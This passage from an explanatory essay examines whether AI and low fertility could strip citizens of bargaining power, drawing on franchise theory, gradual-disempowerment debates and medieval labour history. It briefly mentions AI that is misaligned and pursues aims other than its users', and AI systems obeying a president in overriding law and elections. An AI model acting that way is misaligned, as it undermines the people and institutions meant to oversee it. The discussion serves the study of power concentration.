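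In the intelligence curse, the government grows rich on AI and neglects people because it no longer needs them, whereas in Carvalho's scenario it may be too poor to help them even if it wants to. His self-sufficient family is not fully plausible, since no estate makes its own computer chips and medicines. But robots could also staff the companies that supply these goods, so the family's purchases might not create many jobs for people.

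Carvalho also notes that those who control AI would gain the kind of leverage that workers lose. A company whose systems did much of another country's work could switch them off, which would have the same effect as a national strike.

Carvalho is one of the few writers to include falling births in the argument. With fertility as low as South Korea's, he argues, there will be too few workers to pay for the pensions and healthcare of the old. Slow productivity growth, opposition to immigration and the ease with which rich taxpayers move abroad strain welfare states further. Governments dare not dismantle public pensions, so he expects them to treat AI as a lifeline and refuse to slow it down. In this account, AI reduces people's leverage, and low fertility contributes indirectly by giving governments a reason to hurry its development.

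### Why elites gave away the vote

Carvalho bases the political part of his argument on a well-known theory of how most people got the vote. During the nineteenth century, elites in most Western countries extended the right to vote to people who then used it to tax them. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* that elites did this to prevent revolution. Elites could have handed out money instead, but nobody could trust them to keep paying once the danger of revolt had passed.

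As an example with invented numbers, suppose that poor households look 20 years ahead. A revolt has a 60 per cent chance of success and, if it succeeds, would bring each household £20,000 over that time. Taking part costs a household £3,000 in lost pay and danger, whether or not the revolt succeeds. The expected gain from revolt is therefore 0.6 × £20,000 − £3,000 = £9,000 per household.

Suppose a revolt is possible only about one year in ten, perhaps after a bad harvest or a lost war. In one such year, the elite pays each household £1,000, the most it can raise, and promises the same every year. Households know that it will have no reason to pay in years when they cannot revolt, so they expect only about £1,900 more over the next 19 years. The total of £2,900 is not enough to stop them from revolting.

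If they had the vote, they could tax the elite in quiet years too. At £600 a year, the vote is worth £12,000 to each household. That is more than they expect from a revolt, so they accept it, and the elite keeps most of its property. Elites concede the vote when:

payments in dangerous years < (chance of success × prize) − cost of revolting < value of the vote

Here the three amounts are £2,900, £9,000 and £12,000. If revolt were worth less than £2,900, occasional payments would be enough to prevent it. If it were worth less than nothing, the elite would not have to offer anything.

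The theory has some support from history. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026), which restates it, cites a study by Aidt and Jensen, which found that extensions of the right to vote in Europe between 1820 and 1938 followed signs of a revolutionary threat. The same work describes the welfare state as another way to make a promise last. Elites can evidently make lasting concessions of this kind without sharing power, since the German chancellor Bismarck introduced social insurance in the 1880s while banning the socialist party he was trying to outbid.

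### How AI and fewer people change the threat

A smaller population has fewer potential protesters, but it also has fewer potential police officers. In a city with 100,000 potential protesters and 5,000 police officers, there are 20 protesters for each officer. If the population halves and both groups halve with it, the ratio is still 20 to 1. If machines replace the missing officers, it falls to 10 to 1. Falling births therefore need not make revolt less likely to succeed until a government can automate its police. If automation then cut the chance of success from 60 to 25 per cent, revolt would be worth £2,000, and occasional payments would be enough to prevent it. Below 15 per cent, revolt would not be worth attempting.

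Cheaper repression also raises the cost of taking part in a revolt, because facial-recognition cameras make it easier to punish protesters afterwards. If this raised the cost from £3,000 to £9,500, revolt would be worth £2,500 even with its old chance of success, and the elite could again avoid conceding the vote. Carvalho cites research showing that local governments in China buy facial-recognition technology after unrest, and that it helps to quell further unrest. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that human supporters may waver, whereas a regime could save a copy of a perfectly loyal AI model and keep replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies.

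Replacing workers can make revolt more worthwhile for them, because people who have lost their jobs have no pay to lose by revolting. If lost pay made up £2,000 of the £3,000 cost of revolting, the net gain from revolt would rise from £9,000 to £11,000. *When A.I. Comes for the Elites* warns of a large group of skilled young people without prospects, and says that societies in that position have usually had a revolution or a civil war. Low birth rates would make this group smaller.

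Automation makes repression cheaper for the elite. Suppose that conceding the vote costs the elite £12,000 per household, while repression costs £14,000, of which £5,000 pays for police and £9,000 is output lost because workers are on strike or in prison. The elite concedes the vote. Once machines can replace the missing workers, repression costs only £5,000, and the elite chooses repression instead. *AI Behavioral Science* (2025) describes a formal model of this choice in which automation and repression are complements, meaning that more of one makes the other more worthwhile.

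Replaceable labour can make people more willing to revolt and elites less willing to concede. That would raise the risk of open conflict, and the outcome would depend heavily on how well automated repression works.

### Other reasons democracies arose

A weaker threat of revolt would matter less if fear of revolt did not drive democratisation. Von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, reviews the research on why democracies arose and lasted, and doubts that this fear was the main cause. He notes that countries with heavily armed citizens are not noticeably more democratic. Libyans had 15.5 guns per 100 people in 2007 but still needed NATO's air force to overthrow Gaddafi.

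This is weak evidence against Acemoglu and Robinson. Their theory concerns unrest of all kinds, and a strike or a riot can harm a government even if nobody has a gun. Aidt and Jensen's finding about the timing of reforms is more relevant, and it supports Acemoglu and Robinson.

Von Knebel gives more weight to three other causes. Rulers needed large armies and often granted political rights in return for military service. Employers came to need educated workers, who gained bargaining power. Economic growth also reduced inequality and made wealth easier to move abroad, so elites had less to fear from voters who might tax them.

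One argument is that AI will weaken three conditions that favour democracy: the need for military recruits, the need for a large skilled workforce, and wealth that is mobile and widely owned. Drones reduce the first need and automation reduces the second. If wealth consists of data centres, it may be as hard to move as an oil well, and if a few people own most of it, they have more to lose from democracy.

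AI could also remove some of the advantages that helped democracies last. The Soviet Union's central planners could not process enough information to run an economy well. Von Knebel thinks AI could overcome this problem for autocrats, and considers democracies' advantage in processing information the one most likely to disappear. He admits that modern democracy is so recent that all explanations of why it has lasted rest on small samples.

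Acemoglu and Robinson disagree with von Knebel about whether elites shared power because they feared crowds or because they needed soldiers and skilled workers, but automation would weaken either motive. Automated police would reduce the fear of crowds, and machines would reduce the need for soldiers and workers. Drago and Laine mention a third, more reassuring explanation, that states also came to care more about people because moral ideas changed during the Enlightenment, and AI need not reverse that change.

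### The combined argument

Put together with falling births, the arguments run as follows:

1. Governments and firms serve people partly because people can withhold work, taxes and military service, or revolt. (True at any birth rate.)
2. AI will become a cheaper substitute for most of that cooperation and will make revolt easier to suppress. (True or false regardless of births.)
3. Ageing countries will adopt AI sooner and resist limits on it, because they are short of workers and taxpayers. (Needs falling births.)
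4. A smaller population has fewer potential strikers and protesters, and contributes less to an economy in which machines do much of the work. (Needs falling births.)
5. Votes, laws and property rights will not protect people for long once their refusal costs institutions little. (True or false regardless of births.)
6. Institutions will therefore serve most people less well.

The conclusion follows even without the two premises about births. If AI replaced people's cooperation, citizens would lose leverage even in a country where every family had four children. Falling births can bring the loss sooner or make it larger, but they are not its main cause.

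A shrinking workforce reduces the share of production that a strike can stop, and the reduction is largest midway through the transition. Suppose that people and machines each produce half of a country's output, and that their contributions add up. A general strike stops 50 per cent of production. If the workforce halves and the number of machines stays the same, a strike stops only a third. The reduction is smaller once machines do 90 per cent of the work, when halving the workforce lowers the share from 10 per cent to about 5. There is no reduction while people still do everything, because a general strike then stops all production whatever the size of the population.

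Falling births also help people in two other ways. During the transition, workers in jobs that AI cannot yet do become harder to replace with other people, so each of them may have more leverage even as the whole workforce has less. A smaller population also costs less to support. If taxes on AI raise £300 billion a year, the government can pay £5,000 each to 60 million people or £10,000 each to 30 million. A government that faces half as many protesters also needs half as much money to satisfy them, so the terms each person can get may hardly change.

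Few authors besides Carvalho seem to have linked falling birth rates and AI in an argument about power, though Drago and Laine come close in a footnote. They say the main incentive to admit immigrants is the economic value of their work, so countries would probably admit fewer once AI did that work. People in poorer countries would then lose the leverage they now get from worker shortages abroad.

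*A Future Without Children?*, a newsletter commentary, welcomes the combination of falling birth rates and AI. It recommends using machines to make up for the lack of people because "Robots and AI do not vote, riot, or carry old grievances." The article is an opinion piece and offers little evidence about politics, but it shows why some governments might prefer machines to immigrants or more children.

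*Populectomy.ai* argues that people cooperate on a large scale because nobody can eliminate rivals without many human allies, and that AI would lead to mass killing by removing the need for these allies. Low fertility plays no role in this argument. The argument also lacks a convincing motive for the killing, since people do not usually want to kill everyone whose help they do not need.

### Whether AI must misbehave or someone must seize power

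*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is the most detailed reply to Kulveit and colleagues. Its author thinks their story is convincing only if AI is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims other than those of the people it is meant to serve, or if a small group ends up with power. If workers earn no wages and AI systems own nothing, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. The few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would have honest AI advisers to warn them if they were about to lose control, and could agree to prevent it. The author guesses that well-behaved AI disempowering everyone is ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

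Kulveit answered in the comments that people can keep formal power after losing real power. Britain still collects its taxes in the King's name, although the King has almost no say in them. AI systems in a government might similarly serve the institution while politicians approved whatever the systems produced. If the systems served a president personally instead, the country would become a dictatorship, and Kulveit expects citizens and the rest of the state would resist.

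The reply is a good answer to the claim that everyone would lose power, because nobody has explained well why the most powerful people would let this happen to them. It offers much less reassurance to ordinary citizens such as the bakery's driver, who would be in the same position whether a machine or a billionaire controlled the bakery. The reply's author accepts that most people could lose influence while a few owners and officials kept theirs, and that this could happen without a coup if elites did not interfere with competition.

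### Whether people could stay comfortable without being useful

Some groups have lived well after losing their function. European monarchs gave up nearly all their power, but several of their descendants still have palaces. Many aristocratic families kept land and money after their countries stopped needing them as warriors and local rulers.

One commenter on Kulveit's exchange points out that the British monarchy did not give up its power gently. Parliament's side executed Charles I and later drove out James II, and the French beheaded Louis XVI. Later kings gave way partly because they knew what could happen if they refused. Japan's samurai did worse than the British royal family. Carvalho recalls that conscripted peasants with modern rifles made the samurai's sword skills obsolete, and the samurai soon lost their social position.

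These cases show that a group can stay comfortable after it has lost its function. The families that managed it usually owned a great deal beforehand and were few enough to be cheap to support. Most workers have no estate to fall back on, so they are closer to England's handloom weavers, who sank into poverty when their trade became one of the first to be automated. Even a comfortable monarch has little bargaining power, because a government loses almost nothing if the monarch refuses to cooperate. The reply therefore addresses the fear of destitution only for people who own enough, and it does not address the loss of bargaining power.

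The state could deliberately spread ownership more widely. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that it give everyone a sum from taxes on AI, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the returns. Kulveit objects that property rights depend on a state that enforces them, so people would still rely on the state's goodwill. The reply is that this is completely true today as well. But today's state also needs the work and taxes of the people whose savings it protects. Such a fund would help most if people received it while they could still defend it. *Position* (2026) likewise urges governments to pass taxes on AI before they lose the incentive to look after citizens.

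### Whether law and habit outlast need

Rules often survive the circumstances that produced them. In Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, the vote is worth more than a payment because it still works after the danger of revolt has passed. Voters can elect a government that taxes AI companies and pays for hospitals even if nobody needs the voters' work. Norway's democracy survived its oil income, and the durability of rules is the best reason to think that other democracies could survive AI income.

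How well the law protects people whose work is no longer needed depends on how hard it is for leaders to break it. A president who cancels an election today needs officials to keep working, police to clear the streets and soldiers to obey, and many of them may refuse. If AI systems do those jobs and obey the president, the law loses much of its power to protect people. It keeps far more if the AI systems obey the law or if people still do the jobs. The law is therefore a much stronger safeguard in a state that has automated only its factories than in one that has also automated its police and put them under one person's control.

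Habit can also weaken quickly once people start to break it. Von Knebel cites a study finding that only about a fifth of democracies that begin to slide towards autocracy avoid a complete breakdown. He thinks that even an autocracy might keep providing basic services, as the Gulf states do, because contented people are easier to rule. Those people would have little means of demanding better services.

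### Whether people would see it coming

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios leave out politics. The scenarios include feedback that makes matters worse, such as companies using AI profits to weaken regulation, but omit feedback that could stop this. People act on what they expect, so citizens who expect AI to make them powerless may strike, protest or vote for limits long before it does, just as customers who believe a bank will fail withdraw their money at once.

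AI could help people organise. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) suggests that if many people have AI agents, which can carry out long tasks for them, small groups could draft policies and manage campaigns that used to require a large staff. It adds that unequal access could instead give elites more influence.

Jedlička is right that a slide without opposition is unlikely. But opposition can fail, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI companies to spend some of their growing wealth on influencing policy and public opinion. People can respond most effectively while employers still need them and governments still need their taxes, and in ageing countries a shortage of workers may give them unusual leverage then. Acemoglu and Robinson's reasoning suggests using that leverage to win gains that would be hard to take back. A nurses' union that expects to be weaker in twenty years gains more from a legal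 right or a share of ownership than from a pay rise, which a later government can let inflation erode.

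## Historical comparison: labour shortages after the Black Death

The Black Death is a real counterpart to the island that lost 30 per cent of its workers and had no machines. In the five years after October 1347, this epidemic of bubonic plague killed between 30 and 50 per cent of the people in Europe and the Middle East but left fields, ploughs and buildings intact. Death rates had little to do with a town's size or trade, according to Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama's (2020) research review, *The Economic Impact of the Black Death*. The plague killed 80 per cent of people in Trento and 45 per cent in nearby Verona. Economists therefore treat it almost as an experiment in which labour suddenly became scarce.

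### Deaths and wages in England

The plague reached England in June 1348 and had killed about 55 per cent of the population by the end of 1349. It kept coming back, and England had only about 3 million people in 1500, compared with 5 million in 1300.

Real wages (pay adjusted for prices) fell by about 20 per cent at first, because crops went unharvested, building stopped and prices rose by 27 per cent in two years. They then climbed until the middle of the fifteenth century and fell back as the population recovered. In Florence, however, unskilled workers' real wages rose by 87 per cent between 1348 and 1350.

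On the island, the pay rise ended once the owners let their spare equipment wear out. Land does not wear out, which helps to explain why the medieval gain lasted so long. Jedwab and colleagues use a formula for the effect of population on income per person. If land and other inputs replace each other with an elasticity of 2, it becomes:

income per person, after ÷ before = (1 − s + s × √(people before ÷ people after))²

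If 40 per cent of people die and 75 per cent of income comes from land and other natural resources, income per person rises by about half. If that share is 30 per cent, as in poor countries today, income per person rises by 18 per cent. In an economy of offices and factories, where the share might be 5 per cent, the same loss of people would raise it by only 3 per cent.

The wage record is thin. It comes from craftsmen on large building projects and labourers on large farms, who were probably not typical, and it leaves out how many days they worked. One historian cited by Jedwab and colleagues estimates that peasants worked about 264 days a year when labour was plentiful and 200 to 210 after the plague. If daily pay rose by 50 per cent while the working year shrank from 264 days to 205, yearly earnings rose by only 16 per cent.

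Historians disagree about why people worked fewer days. If they took more holidays because they could afford to, the shorter working year is a sign of bargaining power. But John Hatcher argues that labourers could not find steady work at the high wage rates in the records. If he is right, they had less bargaining power than those rates suggest.

A smaller population also meant smaller markets. English output per person rose less than wages did, partly because trade became more costly. In Spain, which had few people for its land even before the plague, output per person fell.

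### Laws to hold wages down

English employers turned to the law within months. The king's council issued the Ordinance of Labourers in 1349, and Parliament added the Statute of Labourers in 1351. Both capped money wages at roughly their pre-plague level and punished workers who refused a job or left one early. Jedwab and colleagues judge that the limits worked very well in the 1350s but less and less well afterwards.

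The laws weakened because employers gained by breaking them. In an invented example, a lord's harvest is worth 400 pence and needs 100 days of reaping. The legal wage is 2 pence a day, but a neighbour offers 3. If the lord obeys the law, nobody comes and the crop rots. If he pays 3 pence, he spends 300 and keeps 100, so even a fine of 50 pence would leave him better off than obeying. Every lord would keep 200 pence if they all paid 2, but each does better by outbidding the rest. The reapers made a similar calculation, and the many whom courts fined for breaking contracts paid the fines out of their higher wages.

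Employers could hold pay down for longer where one authority controlled the countryside. Florence let wages rise inside the city but not for farm labourers, and fined those who left their farms. Rural real wages fell because food prices had soared. Other towns competed for people, and Orvieto offered newcomers citizenship and ten years without taxes or military service.

### How English serfdom ended

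About half of the English population in 1300 were serfs, peasants who owed their lord labour and fees and could not leave his land without permission. By 1400 the share was about 35 per cent, and by 1500 only a few thousand serfs remained. The historian Mark Bailey, who gives these figures, studied 28 manors and found that serfdom declined there mainly because people moved away, and less because of formal grants of freedom or open resistance. A lord with empty farms could offer better terms or leave the land idle.

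Lords tried to collect the old dues, and governments raised taxes. Both provoked the Peasants' Revolt of 1381. The rebels lost, but serfdom continued to decline.

English wages fell in the sixteenth century as the population grew again, but serfdom did not return. The freedom to leave outlasted the labour shortage that had produced it. This fits Acemoglu and Robinson's point that a right can protect people after the threat they posed has faded. In this case, though, few lords granted the right in a bargain, and most serfs acted as if they already had it.

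### Domar and the case for force

Labour was also scarce in eastern Europe, but lords there imposed or tightened serfdom after 1500, and it lasted into the nineteenth century. In *The Causes of Slavery*, Domar (1969) explained why scarce labour might lead to less freedom.

Suppose good land is free for anyone to farm and a family can grow 100 sacks of grain on it. A landowner who wants to hire the family has to offer 100 sacks, because the family can get that much alone, so he has nothing left. If the government forbids the family to move, and the family needs 50 sacks to survive, the landowner can take the other 50. Domar concluded that a country can have any two of free land, free peasants and landowners who do not work, but never all three.

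His main example was Russia. The state was at war for about half of the sixteenth century and paid its soldiers with estates, which were worthless without peasants. Conquests along the Volga from 1552 opened up better land, and peasants left the centre of the country for it. Landowners competed for those who stayed, and over the century after 1550 the government gradually turned free peasants into serfs by taking away their right to leave.

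Domar argued that scarce labour gives landowners a motive for coercion, but he acknowledged that whether they succeed depends on the government, which his model leaves out. He admitted that his hypothesis was "of little value" for England after the Black Death, where the motive was strong but serfdom declined. He guessed that English landowners were divided, since those who had lost the most peasants wanted other lords' peasants to be free to move.

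### Brenner's answer and a model that combines the two

In 1976 the historian Robert Brenner turned the English case into a general objection to explaining coercion by population. *Contagious Coercion* (2023), a study of plagues and serfdom in the Baltic region, summarises his argument that western Europe lost about the same share of its people as eastern Europe but ended up with less coercion, so population cannot explain the difference. Brenner attributed the difference to class power, since eastern lords, unlike western ones, could act together against their peasants.

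That account only restates the outcome unless it explains why eastern lords were stronger. Jedwab and colleagues report an explanation from the political scientist Margaret Peters. Weak rulers who needed nobles to fight for them let those nobles have serfs. Western rulers could increasingly pay for armies with taxes and loans, so they had less need to allow this. On this view, how free the peasants were depended on how much rulers needed the nobles.

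Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, put both sides of the dispute into one model. A landlord decides how much to spend on coercion, such as guards, and then offers a worker terms. A worker who refuses gets what he could earn elsewhere, minus the harm that the landlord can do to him before he gets away. The landlord offers terms that are only just good enough to accept, so:

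worker's welfare = value of the best alternative − coercion

Landlords coerce workers more when the value of a worker's output far exceeds what the worker could get elsewhere. A labour shortage encourages coercion by raising the price of output, as Domar argued, but it also discourages coercion by improving workers' alternatives. Coercion increases only if the first effect is larger.

In this invented example, a worker's output is worth 100 before the population falls and the worker's alternative elsewhere is worth 60, a gap of 40. In the west, output rises to 130, and the alternative rises to 110 because towns and other manors are short of people. The gap shrinks to 20, so coercion declines. In the east, western demand for grain helps raise output to 130 too, but the alternative reaches only 70 because towns are few and weak. The gap grows to 60, so coercion increases. In the model, a better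 alternative helps workers both directly and by leading landlords to use less coercion.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky fitted this explanation to events whose outcome they already knew. Later studies tested parts of it. Klein and Ogilvie's *Was Domar Right?* analysed 11,349 serf villages in Bohemia in 1757 and found that, on balance, lords used more coercion where labour was scarcer. All the villages belonged to one serf society with similar laws, so the result supports Domar where lords already had control but does not show the effect of scarcity elsewhere.

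Dittmar and Bosshart, in *Political Competition and Economic Divergence*, found that eastern and western German cities had developed in similar ways before the plague. Afterwards, construction and manufacturing in the east fell by a third relative to the west, and local self-government advanced only in the west. An eastern peasant who ran away to town would therefore have found less work there than before. These findings also mean that the weakness of eastern towns, which Acemoglu and Wolitzky use to explain eastern serfdom, was partly a result of politics after the plague.

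Eastern Europe is an imperfect comparison. Nobody has reliable mortality figures for most of the region, its cities with records suffered less than western ones, and serfdom tightened there more than a century after the first outbreak.

### Egypt's lost canals

Egypt, then ruled by a class of soldiers called the Mamluks, lost a quarter to a third of its people in the first outbreak and perhaps more than 40 per cent by the end of the fifteenth century. In *Economic Impact and Consequences of the Plagues on the Medieval Middle East*, Pamuk (2020) reports that wages in Cairo rose and then fell within decades. The table shows what an unskilled worker's daily pay could buy, calculated from prices and monthly wages in *Plagues, Wages, and Economic Change in the Islamic Middle East, 700–1500* (Pamuk and Shatzmiller, 2014), assuming 25 working days a month.

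| Year | Monthly wage (gold dinars) | Wheat per day's pay | Meat per day's pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1323 | 2.0 | 7.0 kg | 1.33 kg |
| 1385 | 2.7 | 8.9 kg | 1.35 kg |
| 1430 | 2.6 | 5.6 kg | 1.49 kg |
| 1480 | 2.6 | 6.6 kg | 1.58 kg |

By 1430 a day's wages bought less wheat than before the plague, though somewhat more meat. Only about a dozen wage observations cover these two centuries, and all come from towns, so they provide little evidence about peasants.

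Historians rely on Stuart Borsch's argument about the countryside. English fields were watered by rain, so survivors could give up the poorest land and farm the best. Egyptian fields depended on canals and dykes, which took roughly the same work to maintain however many people were left. With too few workers, the canals and dykes decayed, floods damaged the land and harvests shrank. Some farmers turned to banditry, which made repairs even harder. Although each peasant was harder to replace, there was less output to bargain over.

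Irrigation cannot be the whole explanation, because Egypt also depended on it during the plague that began in the sixth century, yet wages there were high in 760. A day's pay in Fustat, Cairo's predecessor, then bought about 12 kg of wheat, more than at any other date in Pamuk and Shatzmiller's figures. Pamuk concludes that the long-run effect of a plague depended on institutions, state policy and struggles between groups as well as on deaths. He also notes that births stayed low in the region after the Black Death and that people there widely practised birth control. Low births may have prolonged the shortage of workers.

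### Plague deaths and German votes

If labour scarcity gave workers lasting power, places that lost more people should still differ from other places long afterwards. Jedwab and colleagues cite a test of this in Germany by the political scientists Gingerich and Vogler, who scored each electoral district's exposure to the Black Death by adding up the recorded outbreaks around it, giving more weight to deadlier and closer ones. They then compared the scores with the results of the 1871 election, the first in the new German Empire. One of the parties standing was the Conservative Party, which defended the landed nobility and opposed popular democracy.

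In districts where exposure was one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between districts), the Conservative vote share was 10.6 to 14.1 percentage points lower. Land was also more evenly distributed in these districts. Sixty years later, the same difference in exposure was associated with a Nazi vote share that was 1.7 to 2.8 points lower in 1930 and 3.4 to 8.8 points lower in July 1932.

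Gingerich and Vogler argue that where the plague killed many people, lords could not keep to an agreement not to poach one another's workers, so serfdom gave way. Free workers then built towns, acquired land and learned to govern themselves. Where fewer people died, the agreement held and serfdom persisted or grew harsher. In a sample of 325 towns, those more exposed to the plague were more likely to introduce local elections between 1300 and 1500. This result is weaker than the voting result because it loses statistical significance in some versions of the analysis that control for geography and trade.

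The main difficulty is that east and west differed in much besides plague deaths. The plague was mildest in the north-east, which later became a region of large Prussian estates. The voting result holds after adjustments for medieval towns, ports, rivers, old borders and Prussian rule, so it is fairly good evidence of a link. But over five centuries, some unmeasured difference between the regions could also have affected how people voted.

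The study also suggests that Bohemia and England differed because slightly scarcer labour gave Bohemian lords a reason to tighten their control, while the collapse in the number of English workers made control too expensive.

### When someone else could do the work

Unlike peasants, Jews did work that others could take over. Many Christians blamed them for the plague, and mobs and town authorities killed or expelled about half of the Jewish communities in Europe. Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama studied 124 cities with Jewish communities and found that persecution was less likely where the plague had killed more people. Their explanation is that a city that had lost much of its population depended more on its remaining lenders, merchants and doctors.

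The protective effect was 50 per cent larger in cities where Jews lent money, but it disappeared where other lenders worked nearby. It was also weaker near places where people had earlier accused Jews of ritual murder, so hatred could outweigh economic interest. Massacres also harmed the cities that carried them out, which grew 30 per cent more slowly each century than cities that protected their Jewish residents.

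This is the closest medieval parallel to the argument that institutions protect the people they need and stop protecting them when a replacement arrives. The parallel is limited because a despised minority without political rights was far more vulnerable than most citizens of a modern democracy.

### Low birth rates and a slower shortage

England lost about 55 per cent of its people in two years. The projected fall in South Korea's working-age population is about as large but is spread over 46 years, at about 1.8 per cent a year. A Korean shipyard therefore has decades to buy robots, train older workers or move abroad, while a lord in 1349 needed reapers that summer. By Gingerich and Vogler's reasoning, employers can also cooperate for longer to keep pay down when the number of workers falls slowly.

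The plague killed customers along with workers, whereas low birth rates reduce the number of workers first and leave many retired people who still need food, buses and nurses. If 100 workers serve 100 other people, a plague that halves both groups leaves each worker serving one person, while low fertility that halves only the workers leaves each serving two. In jobs that machines cannot do, low birth rates could therefore make workers scarcer, relative to demand, than the plague did.

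No machine could reap a medieval field, so the Black Death is evidence only about economies where other people are the sole replacement for workers. AI would change workers' alternatives, the part of Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model that helped English serfs most. A serf could leave a harsh lord because the next manor was just as short of people. If a self-driving van can replace one bakery's driver, it can also replace drivers at every other bakery, so the driver can no longer bargain by threatening to work elsewhere.

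Forced labour need not return as a result, because employers have little reason to coerce people whose work is worth little. For the same reason, Domar expected peasants in an overcrowded country to "become free provided they stay poor," with serfdom ending when free workers cost no more than serfs.

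## Historical comparison: mass armies and the right to vote

Most European states continued to force men to fight after serfdom ended. They conscripted young men for little or no pay and punished those who refused. The same states gave ordinary men the vote during the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, often during or soon after a large war. The sociologist Max Weber concluded that "the basis of democratization is everywhere purely military in character". If he was right, replacing soldiers with machines would remove one of the main reasons governments gave people political rights.

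### Why a government might pay soldiers in votes

In *War and Endogenous Democracy* (2008), Ticchi and Vindigni build a model from an idea they quote from Weber. An army can march a conscript to the front, but its officers cannot see how hard he fights. The ruling elite therefore has to offer soldiers something worth the risk, such as money raised by taxing the rich. As in Acemoglu and Robinson's theory of revolt, the vote is more convincing than a promise of money because soldiers can still use it after the danger has passed.

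The elite could break a promise of votes too, once the fighting stops. Ticchi and Vindigni argue that it keeps the promise because another war is fairly likely soon after the last one, and soldiers who feel cheated will not fight in it. The risk of another war falls as peace continues, so the elite extends the vote while it still fears one. In the model, it cannot take the vote back later.

An example with invented numbers shows when this works. A rich household earns £100,000 a year, and soldiers will fight only for concessions that cost it £20,000 a year for ever. If £1 next year counts as 95p today, the concessions cost £400,000 in total at today's value. The chance of a new war is 50 per cent in the year after a war and 2 per cent in each later year of peace. If the household breaks its promise and the soldiers refuse to fight the next war, the enemy wins and takes a share of the household's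 income for good.

| Share of income lost in a defeat | Expected loss from cheating just after a war | Expected loss from cheating after years of peace | What the elite offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | £345,000 | £157,000 | nothing |
| 50% | £576,000 | £262,000 | the vote |
| 80% | £921,000 | £419,000 | money |

Cheating saves £400,000 in each case. If defeat would cost 30 per cent of income, the elite would cheat at once, and soldiers know it. At 80 per cent, the elite would go on paying even after years of peace, so a promise of money is enough. At 50 per cent, it would keep its word just after a war but stop paying later, so only the vote will persuade soldiers to fight.

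Ticchi and Vindigni use this pattern to explain why Prussia, which had powerful neighbours and no natural borders, gave its people social reforms but little power. Britain and the United States, protected by the sea, extended the vote. A British law of 1918 raised the number of voters from 8 million to 21 million. But Ticchi and Vindigni already knew the outcomes when they used geography to judge the size of each threat. Germany also fits less well than they suggest, because the Kaiser promised Prussians an equal vote in 1917, during a desperate war, when their model predicts that an elite would offer only money.

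### Railways and the mass army

A government has to make this bargain only if it needs many of its own people to fight. Earlier states often hired foreigners. About half of the Dutch Republic's soldiers in the seventeenth century were foreign, as were more than four-fifths of the men under Swedish command in several battles late in the Thirty Years War. A ruler who could pay foreigners to fight depended less on the goodwill of his subjects.

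In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2014) asked what created the mass army and what ended it. They collected army sizes for 13 great powers between 1600 and 2000, with 443 observations from years when one of those powers was at war. The average wartime army grew from 95,000 in the seventeenth century to 2.8 million in the twentieth.

Onorato and colleagues' explanation is mostly about food. Armies used to live off the land they crossed, so an army of millions would have starved. Trains could bring food and ammunition as well as men. France first used railways on a large scale in war in 1859. They found that after that year, wartime armies were about 2 million larger on average, and the share of the population in uniform was 2.1 percentage points higher. After 1970, when accurate cruise missiles were becoming available, that share fell by 2.0 points.

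Political ideas seem to have affected army size less than transport did. Revolutionary France declared that every citizen had a duty to defend the nation, and the French army of 1794 was twice as large as it had been at its earlier peak in 1747. But the French army of 1918 was 6.6 times as large as Napoleon's in 1812.

States that wanted large armies might have built more railways, which would make the link between railways and army size misleading. Onorato and colleagues reply that governments expecting war tended to take over existing railways but seldom built more track. They also note that between the Napoleonic Wars and the First World War, Britain's army, which could use trains, grew by 1,231 per cent, while its navy grew by little more than 150 per cent.

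The evidence about missiles is weaker. Great powers fought few wars after 1970, and the link between missiles and smaller armies disappears if the two world wars are left out. Onorato and colleagues also found no clear link between missiles and the end of conscription. It is therefore fairly certain that technology made armies of millions possible, but less certain that it ended them. Even so, ordinary men owed much of their military importance to a change in transport, and new weapons could take that importance away.

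### Whether conscription brought the vote

Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues (2018), in *The Martial Origins of Democracy*, tested the link between conscription and the right to vote with data from 1817 onwards. Conscription made countries more likely to extend the vote to poorer men, but only in wartime. The sample excluded years in which all men could already vote, and covered 1,371 country-years and 47 extensions.

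Conscription had no effect on voting rights for women, whom few states conscripted. Nor did it make other democratic reforms more likely, such as introducing elections or ending a monarch's control over who governs. Ingesson and colleagues conclude that governments gave men the vote in exchange for service. If governments had instead feared a revolt by returning soldiers, conscription should have led to wider reforms, mostly after the fighting ended.

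The timing is weaker evidence than this suggests. Ingesson and colleagues match each year's reforms with conditions in the year before, so a law passed in 1919 counts as a wartime reform if the country was fighting in 1918. They also observe few reforms, and an earlier study that mainly compared countries with one another found no effect of conscription on democracy.

There is at least as much evidence that fear of revolution expanded voting rights as there is that war did. In *Workers of the World, Unite!*, Aidt and Jensen (2014) measured the threat of revolution by revolutionary events in neighbouring countries. They found robust evidence that this threat expanded voting rights, and some evidence that war led to reform. The two causes can coincide. Germany became a democracy in 1919 after losing a war and during a revolution, so we cannot separate their effects there.

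### Women, neutral countries and dictatorships

New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 and Finland in 1906, and neither was fighting a mass war. Ticchi and Vindigni argue that women elsewhere earned the vote through war work, especially in factories. President Woodrow Wilson asked the US Senate for women's suffrage as a war measure in 1918, and some campaigners threatened to do less war work if women did not get the vote. But French and Belgian women also worked through the First World War, and they could not vote in national elections on the same terms as men until the Second World War was ending or over.

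Ticchi and Vindigni's list of wartime reforms includes Denmark in 1915, Sweden in 1918 and the Netherlands in 1919, all neutral in the First World War. These countries extended the vote without sending their men to fight, but they do not refute the theory, because neutral governments still feared invasion.

Dictatorships have also raised huge conscript armies. The Soviet Union conscripted millions of men in the Second World War and gave them no real choice in elections afterwards. Ingesson and colleagues cite research finding that autocracies are more likely than democracies to introduce conscription. A government can punish deserters and appeal to patriotism, and soldiers facing a brutal invader may fight hard without being promised political rights.

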